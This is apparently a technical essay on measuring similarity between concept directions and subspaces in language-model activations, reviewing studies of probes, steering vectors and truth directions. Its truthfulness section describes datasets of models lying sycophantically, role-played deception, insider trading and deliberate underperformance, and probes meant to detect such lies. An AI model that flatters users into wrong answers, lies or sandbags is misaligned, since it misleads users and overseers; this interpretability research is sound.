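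Whether the problem arises in a language model depends on where in the model the activations are taken from. Many current models apply RMSNorm before each layer uses the activations, dividing each activation by a multiple of its Euclidean length. A linear map A generally changes the relative lengths of activations, so adjusting the next weights can't compensate for it. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling are harmless, and these don't change cosines. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher et al., 2026) argues for this reason that the usual origin and metric aren't arbitrary for these activations. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that the network uses the length of the whole activation, not that later layers depend on the angle between two concept directions.

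The reply doesn't cover places with no normalization between the two multiplications. After the final RMSNorm, a model multiplies λ(x) directly by the word vectors γ(y). Park and colleagues point out that replacing γ(y) with Aγ(y) and λ(x) with A⁻ᵀλ(x) leaves every next-word probability the same, so training can't favour one choice of A. Attention has a similar freedom, because its basic form uses query and key vectors only through their dot products. Yao and colleagues mention KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored tokens according to the cosines between their keys. It could discard different tokens under two sets of weights that compute the same function.

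### Probe weights and differences in means

The two transformation rules show that a probe's weights and a difference in means are different kinds of object, even though both are lists of d numbers. The weights turn an activation into a number, while the difference in means is a displacement from one activation to another. Yao and colleagues prove that converting one kind into the other in a way that works in all coordinates requires extra information, such as an inner product. A plain cosine between a probe and a steering vector implicitly uses the Euclidean inner product.

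In 2014, Haufe and colleagues described the practical consequences for researchers who train classifiers on brain recordings. Suppose the first coordinate is h₁ = z + n, where z is the concept and n is unrelated noise, and the second coordinate is h₂ = n. The best probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels the noise. Someone reading these weights might think that the second coordinate represents the concept too, but it contains only noise. When z changes, the activation moves along (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues call this second vector a pattern, and they show how to compute it from the weights:

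a = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

Each entry of a is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's output, divided by the output's variance. In the example, if z has variance 1, the formula gives a = (1, 0) no matter how strong the noise is.

For a yes-or-no concept, the same conversion connects a probe to the difference in means δ. The least-squares probe points along Σ⁻¹δ, as noted in the discussion of LEACE, so multiplying its weights by Σ gives the direction of δ. But the plain cosine between the weights and δ can be small. For example, if the coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 0.01, and δ = (1, 0.1), the weights point along (0.01, 10), and their cosine with δ is only 0.10. A researcher might conclude from this that the probe and the difference in means had found different concepts, although each direction can be computed from the other using Σ.

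We should therefore convert one of them before comparing. The conversion requires a good estimate of the covariance, which is hard to get with fewer examples than dimensions. For a ridge probe, we also have to add the penalty term λ/n to each variance, or the conversion won't give the difference in means. Converting doesn't remove confounds such as text length.

### Whitening

One way to address coordinate dependence is to agree on standard coordinates. Whitening multiplies the centred activations by Σ^(−1/2) so that they have equal variance in every direction. A steering vector v becomes Σ^(−1/2)v, and a probe's weights w become Σ^(1/2)w. The ordinary inner product in the new coordinates is therefore v₁ᵀΣ⁻¹v₂ for steering vectors and w₁ᵀΣw₂ for probes. The second is the numerator of the covariance-weighted cosine.

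Mixing these up can be worse than not whitening at all. The more familiar Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far apart two data points are, uses Σ⁻¹. Using Σ⁻¹ to compare the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) from earlier gives a cosine of almost exactly −1, even though the probes' outputs have a correlation of 0.998.

When we whiten, we assume that one standard deviation is an equally important step in every direction. This may be reasonable if we want to know how unusual a displacement is. But for steering vectors, whitening also magnifies errors in directions along which activations barely vary. If two coordinates have variances of 100 and 0.01, an error in the second counts 100 times as much as an equal error in the first. The result also depends on which texts we use to estimate Σ.

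### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues choose a causal inner product, meaning one that makes the vectors of any two causally separable concepts perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other, as with the language of a word and whether it refers to a man or a woman.

This requirement alone doesn't settle the choice. With 4,096 mutually separable concepts in 4,096 dimensions, it gives 8,386,560 equations, one for each pair, but an inner product has 8,390,656 free numbers. Park and colleagues add the assumption that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of separable concepts are uncorrelated. That still leaves 4,096 free numbers, and they set these to 1 without claiming a principled reason. The result is

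⟨γ₁, γ₂⟩ = γ₁ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ₂

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors over the vocabulary. It also gives a formula for the vector that changes a concept from the one that reads it, λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W. They used this formula to turn "king" into "queen" in the experiment described earlier.

Most of their 27 concepts in Llama-2-7B were nearly perpendicular under this inner product, while related ones, such as verb forms or pairs of languages, overlapped. The perpendicular results are weak evidence because unrelated vectors in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* similarly objects that perpendicular concepts appear even where they shouldn't. The same caution applies to *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which treats values near zero under this inner product as a sign that language concepts are approximately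 separable. The overlaps are more informative, but shared endpoints could produce some of them. The vectors for "verb to -ing form" and "verb to past tense" both start from the plain verb, so they could have a cosine of around 0.5 by default, like two concepts with one control group.

Acharya and colleagues tested whether the causal inner product helps carry concept vectors from one language to another. They whitened each language's space, found the rotation that best aligned the two, and compared this with using a rotation alone. As a control, they repeated the test with fake covariances that had the same variances along random directions. Over 68 combinations of model and language pair, real whitening beat the plain rotation 50.3% of the time and fake whitening beat it 51.0%, both close to the 50% expected by chance (p = 0.95 for the difference between real and fake whitening).

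However, this may not be a fair test of the theory. The study whitened with Cov(γ)^(−1/2), which is right for word vectors, but the concept vectors elsewhere in the study are differences between activations. For activations, the theory as Nguyen and Leng write it out requires the inverse transformation, Cov(γ)^(1/2). Another of the study's findings fits the theory. Differences between word vectors lay mostly in directions where the vocabulary varies a lot, while differences between activations lay mostly in directions where it varies little. The formula λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W predicts such a shift because it divides each component by its variance.

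### Other proposals, and why no single one is enough

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) argues that no fixed inner product can be enough, because the natural geometry of λ(x) isn't flat. The standard approximation for a softmax output shows why. If we add a small vector v to λ(x), the next-word distribution changes by about

½ vᵀ Cov_x(γ) v

as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between two distributions. Cov_x(γ) is again a covariance of the word vectors, but each word now counts in proportion to its probability after the text x. A push that separates "king" from "queen" has a large effect after "Long live the" and almost none after a text where neither word is likely, so two vectors can be perpendicular in one context and not in another. The paper proposes a form of steering based on this geometry. When the aim is to change "maintain"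 to "maintains", ordinary steering gives probability to unrelated words such as "to" along the way, whereas the new method moves it directly between the two forms. This approach assumes that next-word probabilities are what matters, and the formula describes the final layer only.

The atomic inner product, defined in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025), instead assumes that activations are sums of basic units called atoms, and it makes different atoms perpendicular. No inner product on d dimensions can do this for more than d vectors, so if a model has more atoms than dimensions, the definition can hold only approximately. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker condition. If each activation combines at most K atoms, the inner product of any two different atoms must be smaller than 1/(2K − 1), which is about 0.01 for K = 50. This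 inner product is useful for checking whether a proposed set of atoms can be told apart. It is less suited to deciding whether two concepts are related, because it assumes that distinct atoms should be as close to perpendicular as possible.

Requiring an inner product to be independent of coordinates doesn't determine which one to use. For the vectors that read a concept from λ(x), we could weight by the covariance of λ(x) over some set of texts, or by the inverse covariance of the word vectors over the vocabulary. Both products stay the same under any invertible A, but they can give different results because the first depends on the texts and the second on the vocabulary.

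Which measure to use depends on what the comparison is for. Probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) give almost the same output on data where the second coordinate barely varies, so 0.998 is the right answer if we want to know whether they will flag the same texts. But if we add these vectors to the activations, and the later layers respond only to the second coordinate, one vector pushes the output up and the other pushes it down by the same amount. In that case, the plain cosine of −0.8 describes their effects much better.

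## How two subspaces are compared

Cosine similarity and its variants compare two vectors. If a concept has several dimensions, the comparison involves at least one subspace. The simplest case compares a single vector with a subspace.

### A vector and a subspace

The projection share, used earlier to score language subspaces, can be written for a vector v and a subspace with orthonormal basis U as

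|Uᵀv|² / |v|²

It is 0 when v is perpendicular to the whole subspace and 1 when v lies inside it. Its square root is the cosine of the angle between v and the subspace.

In 4,096 dimensions, the vector v = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, …) has a cosine of 0.5 with each of the first three axes, an angle of 60 degrees. Its projection share in the subspace spanned by those axes is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, so v is only 30 degrees from the subspace. Someone who compared v with the axes one at a time would see three moderate similarities and could miss that most of v lies in their span.

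Whether 0.75 is high depends on the size of the space. Here the random baseline, k/d, is 3/4,096, so 0.75 is about 1,000 times the baseline. In a four-dimensional space, the same vector and the same three axes would still give 0.75, which is also the average for a random vector.

Two directions can also have a cosine of zero and belong to the same subspace. The vectors (1, 0, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, …) are perpendicular, and each has a projection share of 1 in the plane they span. In a more realistic example, the circle of weekdays, probes for the horizontal and vertical coordinates could be perpendicular, although each reads one of the same feature's two coordinates.

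### Principal angles

The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between any vector in one and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the ones already found, and so on until the smaller subspace has no dimensions left. In practice, the angles can be computed without a search. If the columns of A and B are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of AᵀB, the matrix of dot products between the two bases.

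For example, let A have the columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and let B have the columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Then AᵀB has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.6). Its singular values are 1 and 0.6, so the principal angles between the planes spanned by the columns are 0 and 53 degrees. The first angle is 0 because the planes share a line.

The shared line is harder to see in another basis. The vectors (1, 0.6, 0.8)/√2 and (1, −0.6, −0.8)/√2 span the same plane B, but AᵀB has the rows (0.71, 0.71) and (0.42, −0.42). None of these four cosines is close to 1, yet the singular values are still 1 and 0.6. *Cross-Subspace Alignment and Dimension Selection* (Chandak and Yun, 2026) proves that the singular values never depend on the choice of bases, even when the subspaces have different ranks.

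Two subspaces can share a line without being related. Any two planes through the origin in three dimensions share at least a line, and in d dimensions, subspaces of ranks k and l must do so whenever k + l is greater than d. In thousands of dimensions, however, two unrelated planes almost never share a line.

### Several summaries of the same angles

Most researchers reduce the principal angles to one number. Ye and Lim (2014), in *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*, list eight distances in common use. They also give a theorem that any distance between subspaces of equal dimension must be a function of the principal angles if it stays the same when we rotate both subspaces together. The eight distances therefore differ only in how they combine the angles, but the choice of distance can change which of two pairs of subspaces counts as closer.

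The table compares three pairs of subspaces. In the first, two planes share a line and are otherwise perpendicular. In the second, both angles between the planes are 45 degrees. In the third, a plane lies inside a subspace of rank 10. The Grassmann distance is the square root of the sum of the squared angles between two subspaces. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023) use it in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* to relate concept subspaces in image classifiers.

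| Summary | Shared line (0°, 90°) | Both tilted (45°, 45°) | Plane inside rank 10 (0°, 0°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest angle | 0° | 45° | 0° |
| Largest angle | 90° | 45° | 0° |
| Mean angle | 45° | 45° | 0° |
| Mean cosine | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Mean squared cosine | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Grassmann distance | 90° | 64° | 0° |
| Chordal distance with rank penalty | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.83 |

The first pair is closer than the second when measured by the smallest angle, but the second is closer when measured by the largest angle, the mean cosine or the Grassmann distance. The two pairs tie on the other three measures.

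The largest angle is informative when it is small. In a toy transformer with 64-dimensional activations, Emneby and colleagues compared planes found by probes with a plane found by DAS and reported only the larger of the two angles. For a ridge probe it was 28.9 degrees, so the smaller angle can't be more than that. For a least-squares probe it was 89.8 degrees, so the two planes could share a line or be nearly perpendicular in every direction.

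The mean squared cosine is the easiest to interpret because it is the average projection share of the smaller subspace's basis vectors in the larger subspace. In the third column, every vector in the plane lies inside the rank-10 subspace, so all the measures based only on the angles treat the two as identical, even though eight dimensions of the larger subspace have no counterpart in the plane. Ye and Lim deliberately accept this in their distance for unequal ranks. They measure from the smaller subspace to the nearest subspace of the same rank inside the larger one, so the distance is zero whenever one contains the other.

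Chandak and Yun instead use a chordal distance that penalizes a difference in rank:

√(k + l − 2Σᵢcos²θᵢ)

By this measure the third pair is the furthest apart of the three. The penalty makes sense if both ranks are meaningful, but a rank may only reflect the number of labels or when someone stopped adding directions. Dividing the sum of squared cosines by each rank in turn is safer. For the third pair this gives 1 and 0.2, because the plane lies entirely inside the larger subspace but covers only a fifth of it.

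### What random subspaces give

The mean squared cosine between two random subspaces of a d-dimensional space is l/d on average, where l is the larger rank. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* to compare rank-2 subspaces for different categories of refusal. In Llama-3-8B, the random control was 0.0005, which matches the expected 2/4,096, and the overlap between the refusal subspaces averaged 0.67. In two other models, this overlap averaged 0.27 and 0.33.

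Mean angles are harder to judge by eye because the angle expected by chance depends on the rank k and the dimension d. For two random subspaces, the mean cosine is roughly 0.85√(k/d) when k is much smaller than d. This corresponds to an angle of 88.7 degrees for rank 3 in 4,096 dimensions and 79 degrees for rank 10 in 200 dimensions, so a mean angle of 79 degrees is at chance level in the second case but far from it in the first.

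As with single vectors, these baselines are too low if activations vary mostly in relatively few dimensions. Recomputing the subspaces with shuffled labels gives a fairer baseline. If activations varied mostly in 100 dimensions, two unrelated rank-2 subspaces would have a mean squared cosine of about 0.02 instead of 0.0005. The refusal overlaps would still be well above that baseline, but smaller overlaps might not be.

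### What angles miss

Principal angles depend only on the two subspaces, not on how the data are distributed. In the earlier example of two probes, with variances of 100 and 0.01, projections onto (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a correlation of 0.9998 even though the directions are perpendicular.

Two measures compare the projected data directly. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a combination of the coordinates in one subspace and a combination in the other that correlate as strongly as possible, then for a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the canonical correlations are the singular values of

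(AᵀΣA)^(−1/2) AᵀΣB (BᵀΣB)^(−1/2)

This is AᵀB again, with each direction weighted by how much activations vary along it. When both subspaces are one-dimensional, the only canonical correlation is the absolute value of the covariance-weighted cosine.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) gives one number for the whole comparison. Let X and Y hold the coordinates of every example in the two subspaces, centred on their means. Then

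CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. At rank 1, CKA is the squared correlation.

CCA and CKA can give very different results. Suppose two planes share one coordinate with a variance of 0.01, and each also has a coordinate of its own with a variance of 100, uncorrelated with everything else. The first canonical correlation is 1, because CCA finds the shared coordinate however small its variance is. CKA is about 0.00000001, because the shared coordinate contributes almost nothing to the total variance. CCA also overfits easily, and with about as many dimensions as examples, it will find a near-perfect correlation between any two sets of coordinates.

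### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

Language models often say they are confident about answers they get wrong. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) examines whether models represent their accuracy separately from the confidence they state. One ridge probe predicted the share of 50 attempts at a question that the model got right, using activations from a prompt for only an answer. Another predicted stated confidence, using activations from a prompt for only a rating. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence on test questions. The cosine between their weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

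The two concepts could still share dimensions that a single pair of vectors would miss, so Miao and Ungar reduced the activations to 200 principal components and probed repeatedly to collect ten directions for each concept. The mean principal angle was between 76.0 and 79.6 degrees, depending on the layer, compared with 79.1 ± 0.8 degrees for random subspaces. The smallest angle was never below 56.8 degrees, which they say rules out hidden shared structure.

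The smallest angle needs its own baseline, which the paper doesn't give. For two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 200-dimensional space, random-matrix theory predicts a smallest angle of about 67 degrees, give or take two. The smallest angle at some layers is therefore lower than expected by chance, and so is the lowest mean angle. The overlap is still small, since even at 56.8 degrees the squared cosine is only 0.30.

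Their other tests also found a small overlap. With five directions per concept, the largest canonical correlation was between 0.23 and 0.36 at most layers and peaked at 0.40. After they removed all ten accuracy directions, a confidence probe kept 96–99% of its explained variance. An accuracy probe kept less, 72–96%, after they removed the confidence directions. The loss of more than a quarter at some layers is hard to interpret without knowing how much the probe would lose from removing ten unrelated directions.

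The near-zero cosine also depends on how one measures the concepts. When Miao and Ungar compared differences in means instead of probe weights, the cosine reached 0.26 with the rating-only prompt and fell to −0.63 with a prompt for both a rating and an answer. Some separation between the probes also follows from the model's behaviour. If its stated confidence barely tracks its accuracy, good probes for the two should have barely correlated outputs, however the model arranges the information.

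### Knowing an answer and choosing it

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) examines a similar mismatch. A linear probe can often find the right answer in a model's activations when the model picks a wrong one. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the probe was about 20 percentage points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B.

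Park, Pyun and Jo trained a "knowledge" probe on the correct options and a "prediction" probe on the options the model chose. Each probe has one weight vector per option. Adding the same vector to every weight vector doesn't change the probe's predictions, so they first subtracted the average weight vector from each one. For a question with four options, the resulting vectors span a subspace of at most three dimensions.

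In the middle layers, the mean principal angle between the two subspaces was 60–80 degrees. In later layers it rose to nearly 90, about the same as the random baseline of 88.7. But at the layers of most interest, CKA was between 0.4 and 0.8, compared with at most about 0.2 for random subspaces. An angle near 90 degrees therefore doesn't show that the two signals are unrelated, because two almost perpendicular subspaces can give similar coordinates for the same questions, as in the example with variances of 100 and 0.01.

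Noise could account for part of the angle. The training sets ranged from 2,208 to 15,000 questions, and probes with thousands of weights per option are unlikely to be stable when trained on the smallest sets. If two knowledge probes trained on separate halves of the same benchmark were also 80 degrees apart, the angle between knowledge and prediction would mean little. The study doesn't include this comparison.

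Park, Pyun and Jo also found that benchmarks with larger angles had larger gaps between knowledge and prediction. Across eight benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.976 in Llama (p = 0.001) and 0.619 in Qwen (p = 0.106). We should expect some correlation whatever the model does internally, because the gap is defined as the share of questions on which the knowledge probe and the model disagree. A larger gap therefore means that the two probes are fitted to labels that differ more. An intervention provides better evidence that the subspaces matter. Matching an activation's coordinates in the prediction subspace to those in the knowledge subspace raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to as much as 73.5%.

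### One addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours

In the third study, *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used an overlap between subspaces as a clue and then tested it. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock, and plain additions. For each of the four tasks, they used DAS to find separate subspaces for the starting point, the number of steps and the answer. The best subspaces had rank 8 for months and weekdays and 14–16 for hours and addition.

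Feucht and colleagues measured overlap between tasks by the mean cosine of the principal angles. Around layers 16–20, the answer subspaces overlapped far more than 1,000 random pairs of rank 16, for which the formula above gives a mean cosine of about 0.05. A high score does not mean that two subspaces are the same, since, as they note, a rank-8 subspace inside a rank-16 one would score 1. They also started each DAS search among the top principal components of the activations, so even unrelated searches would probably end closer together than random subspaces of the full space. The rise in overlap around these layers is better evidence than its level, because the searches started in the same way at every layer.

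The subspaces were also interchangeable. Feucht and colleagues combined the answer subspaces for two tasks and swapped the part of the activation in the combined subspace between prompts. With "6 + 8 =" as the source and a question about months as the base, the model tended to answer "February", the month that 14 corresponds to when the count restarts after 12. With "six months after August" as the source and an addition as the base, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Swaps from months to addition gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time.

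Llama therefore seems to add the numbers first and then convert the sum to a month. Engels and colleagues found circles for weekdays and months, which suggest rotation instead, but these circles appear at the token that names the starting month or day. Layer 18 does the addition at the last token, where probes don't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22–25. The model's mistakes also fit this account. Rotation would make questions about months equally easy whether or not the answer wrapped around into a new year, but the model answered all of them correctly when the sum was at most 12 and only 55% when the answer wrapped around.

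To find the neurons responsible, they looked for those in layer 18 whose output vectors projected strongly onto the answer subspace for addition. Their threshold was equivalent to a projection share of 0.16, about 40 times the chance level of 16/4,096. Only 28 neurons passed, or 0.2% of the layer's neurons. Silencing them cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, whereas silencing all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. With one exception, every neuron that passed the same test for months, weekdays or hours was among the 28.

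The neurons form clusters, each of which tracks the sum in a cycle of a different length: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For example, the cluster for 2 distinguishes odd sums from even ones, and the cluster for 10 tracks the last digit. Different clusters write in perpendicular directions, so the pairwise cosines between these directions would be zero even though the clusters together represent a single number.

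## Whether truthfulness is one direction or many

Whether a low cosine between two directions shows that they represent separate concepts has mattered most in the debate over truthfulness. A direction that separates true statements from false ones could serve as a lie detector, but only if it also works on topics and kinds of lies absent from its training data.

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark argued that language models represent the truth of simple factual statements linearly, and that the direction generalizes to other topics and sentence structures. Levinstein and Herrmann had already found that probes designed by Azaria and Mitchell failed on negated statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained this failure in *Truth is Universal* (2024) by proposing that models represent truth in a two-dimensional subspace.

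### Negation and the second dimension

Suppose the mean activation for true affirmative statements minus the mean for false ones is g + p, and the same difference for negated statements is g − p. The vector g is then a general truth direction, and p is a direction whose relation to truth reverses when a sentence contains "not". If g and p are perpendicular, the cosine between the two differences is

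(|g|² − |p|²) / (|g|² + |p|²)

Two truth directions can be perpendicular and still share a general component. When g and p are equally long, the cosine between the two differences is zero, but both differences contain g, and a probe along g would work for both kinds of sentence.

When p is longer than g, the cosine is negative, and a probe trained on affirmative statements tends to rank false negated statements above true ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports this in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from layer 4 onward, but in layers 4–10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. This means they separated true from false negated statements almost perfectly but with the sign reversed, so they were detecting a consistent feature. They may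 have been detecting whether the city and country belong together, which matches truth only in statements without "not".

At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analyzed, each explained about 33%. If these shares are proportional to |p|² and |g|², the formula gives a cosine of about −0.58 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. The general direction became dominant in the middle layers, where the probes also began to work on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing and not a fixed property of truth.

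Other work on negation fits this account. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) finds that attention moves the representation of "not" to the word it negates in early and middle layers, and that later layers play little role. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) applies interchange interventions to problems that combine an assumption with a claim. Subspaces for the polarity of one sentence work much worse at the answer token than near that sentence, while a subspace for relative polarity works in both places.

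The choice of layer also complicates a claim about model size. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They infer that only capable models have a consistent truth direction. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, and they probed each model at only one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where g and p are about equally strong, so the two failures may be due more to the layer than to the model.

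*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that, in a small model, a single axis found without training a classifier had an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.989 for a linear probe on the full activations. A linear probe also uses only one direction, so the gap shows that the probe's direction is better, not that truth needs a second dimension.

### Seven question-answering datasets

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for many directions. They had Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4 Mini and Llama-3.1-8B answer questions from seven datasets: four on general topics, one on biology and two on arithmetic. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct. For each dataset, they trained a logistic probe to predict this verdict from the activation at the end of the answer.

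Probes trained on three datasets of factual questions worked on each other's datasets, but those for biology and arithmetic transferred poorly. Most cosines between the probes in Qwen were below 0.5, and the pair with the highest, above 0.7, also transferred well. Across pairs, cosine correlated with transfer at 0.59, accounting for 35% of the variance. The reported p-value of 0.000038 overstates the evidence. It is about what 42 independent pairs would give, but these 42 pairs come from only seven probes and have only 21 different cosines.

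"Orthogonal" is also too strong for cosines below 0.5, since two random vectors in Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.017. But shuffled labels can give a much higher baseline. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) recomputed differences in means with shuffled labels in six models, and the 95th percentile of the cosines was between 0.30 and 0.50. Probe weights depend more on low-variance directions than differences in means do, so their baseline could be quite different. A cosine of 0.3 is hard to interpret without a shuffled-label baseline and a noise ceiling for the same probes.

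Azizian and colleagues also tested whether the other six probes could be combined into one for the seventh dataset. They restricted the new probe's weights to

w = α₁w₁ + … + α₆w₆

and trained only the six coefficients and a constant. This probe did worse than an unrestricted one, which they take as direct evidence that the directions are orthogonal. But we would expect the same result if there were a general direction. Suppose each probe's weights are a shared vector g plus a part specific to its dataset. A combination of six probes can approximate g by averaging out the specific parts, but it can't supply the seventh dataset's specific part, which the unrestricted probe is free to use. The test therefore shows that specific directions help, not that a general one is missing.

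In another comparison, a probe trained on all seven datasets did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes. Azizian and colleagues argue that if the directions overlapped, adding them would have caused destructive interference. However, vectors that point the same way reinforce one another, so even seven identical probes would show no interference when added. Both the joint probe and the sum did only slightly worse than the separate probes, which is evidence against the conclusion that the geometries are irreconcilable.

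### Five kinds of truth and two unusual kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tried to reconcile the two views in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. They placed the statements in the replies of Llama-3.3-70B and trained a logistic probe for each type. They also built two datasets of unusual lies:

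- **Sycophantic lying:** the model answers a science question, then answers it again after a user who claims expertise has proposed an answer. It counts as lying if it switches from its original answer to the user's.
- **Expectation-inverted lying:** the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements then count as lies, because the user expects false ones.

Three existing benchmarks, on role-play, insider trading and deliberate underperformance, brought the total to ten datasets. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own dataset. The probes for the five truth types also worked well on one another's datasets, but they scored only about 0.55 on the two unusual kinds of lie. A single probe trained on all ten datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probe.

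Plain cosine predicted transfer between probes poorly. The definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements and the sycophancy probe had only 0.60 on definitional ones, although the plain cosine was near zero in both cases. Across all pairs, plain cosine explained 56% of the variance in transfer, while the covariance-weighted cosine explained 98%. The definitional and empirical probes are nearly perpendicular but still classify the same statements, so a low cosine does not imply that two probes represent separate concepts.

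The joint probe's success doesn't establish a shared direction either. Suppose truth changes only the first coordinate in one dataset and only the second in another, and the unused coordinate stays roughly constant in each. A probe with weights (1, 1) would then distinguish true from false statements in both datasets, although they share no truth direction. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be sums of specific ones.

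### Removing general directions, then specific ones

To look for directions at both ends of the spectrum, they adapted repeated probing into a two-stage procedure:

1. Run repeated probing on all the datasets together. This gives the general directions. Then do the same for groups of related datasets, to remove what only some of them share.
2. Run it on one dataset at a time, using what is left. This gives the specific directions.

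The first general direction classified between 85% and 100% of examples correctly, depending on the dataset. The specific directions did well on their own dataset and were usually close to chance on the others. The method itself partly produces this pattern, because its first stage is meant to continue until little transferable information remains.

We also can't count truth concepts by counting these directions. Ten datasets have ten differences between the mean activations for true and false examples, one per dataset. By the theorem in *LEACE*, removing the span of those ten vectors would stop any linear probe from beating a constant guess on that data. Ying and colleagues removed 14 directions by the count in their main text, and up to 22 by the counts in their captions. Probes still succeeded because removing directions found by repeated probing can leave a difference between the means.

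A separate experiment used LEACE to erase one truth type and then retrained the other probes. Each probe still classified its own statements perfectly, but now transferred to some datasets and failed on others. This is better evidence for directions of intermediate generality, since a single general direction would not produce such mixed results.

They also tested whether the directions affect behavior. They added each one at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and measured the difference in log-probability between the right answer and a wrong answer of the same type, on 1,024 factual questions. Specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, equivalent to multiplying the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by 1.05 and 0.93.

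The specific directions may have done better because many of them came from datasets of facts, and the test questions were also about facts. The sycophancy direction made the answers worse than the general direction did. A test on sycophantic lies might therefore rank the directions differently.

### What the 0.98 shows

The covariance-weighted cosine is the correlation between two probes' outputs. Since the second probe nearly reproduces the test labels, a high weighted cosine nearly guarantees a high AUROC for the first. Under the formulas given earlier for normally distributed outputs, an AUROC of 0.62 corresponds to a weighted cosine of about 0.21, and an AUROC of 0.28 to about −0.38. Both weighted cosines can be calculated without assuming anything about how the model represents truth.

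Simulations in the same study support this reading. Ying and colleagues generated artificial data from five distributions, without a language model, and R² was still between 0.957 and 0.999. The theory that Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte later developed predicts that the relationship breaks down when the second probe separates the classes poorly or when one class is much more common than the other. The 0.98 is therefore good evidence that plain cosine was the wrong measure for predicting transfer, but it isn't evidence for a spectrum of truth directions.

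It also doesn't show whether two probes depend on the same mechanism. Pandey examined this more directly by finding the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) whose outputs differed most between true and false statements, then doing the same for prompts in which the user states a right or a wrong answer. In twelve models, the two tasks shared 40–87% of their top heads. Probe weights for the two tasks had a cosine of about 0.1, but in six models the differences in means had cosines of 0.44–0.73, all above the 95th percentile for shuffled labels.

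When Pandey silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, the rate at which the model agreed with wrong users rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey describes this as one circuit for detecting falsehood, but the steady accuracy suggests that the model doesn't need these heads to judge facts, even though they carry the relevant signal. The same heads can also write in different directions. For opinions with no right answer, many of the top heads were the same, but the cosine between the opinion direction and the factual direction was below 0.14.

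### Whose statements, and how hard?

Part of the disagreement comes from the data. For the five truth types, Ying and colleagues supplied the statements, while Azizian and colleagues used answers the models generated. A probe that predicts a model's own mistakes may be detecting uncertainty, and the signs of uncertainty could differ between an obscure name and an arithmetic slip. In that case, low cosines between such probes would be weak evidence about how the model represents the truth of a sentence it is given.

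Results from supplied statements support this distinction. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" and applied it to statements about cities, where its average AUROC at layer 25 was 0.96, so arithmetic isn't isolated in this case. But a probe for equations with two operations transferred only weakly, and truth was hard to detect at all in equations with three. Difficulty could also contribute to the failures on sycophancy, because Llama-3.3-70B deferred to users more often on questions where it had been less confident.

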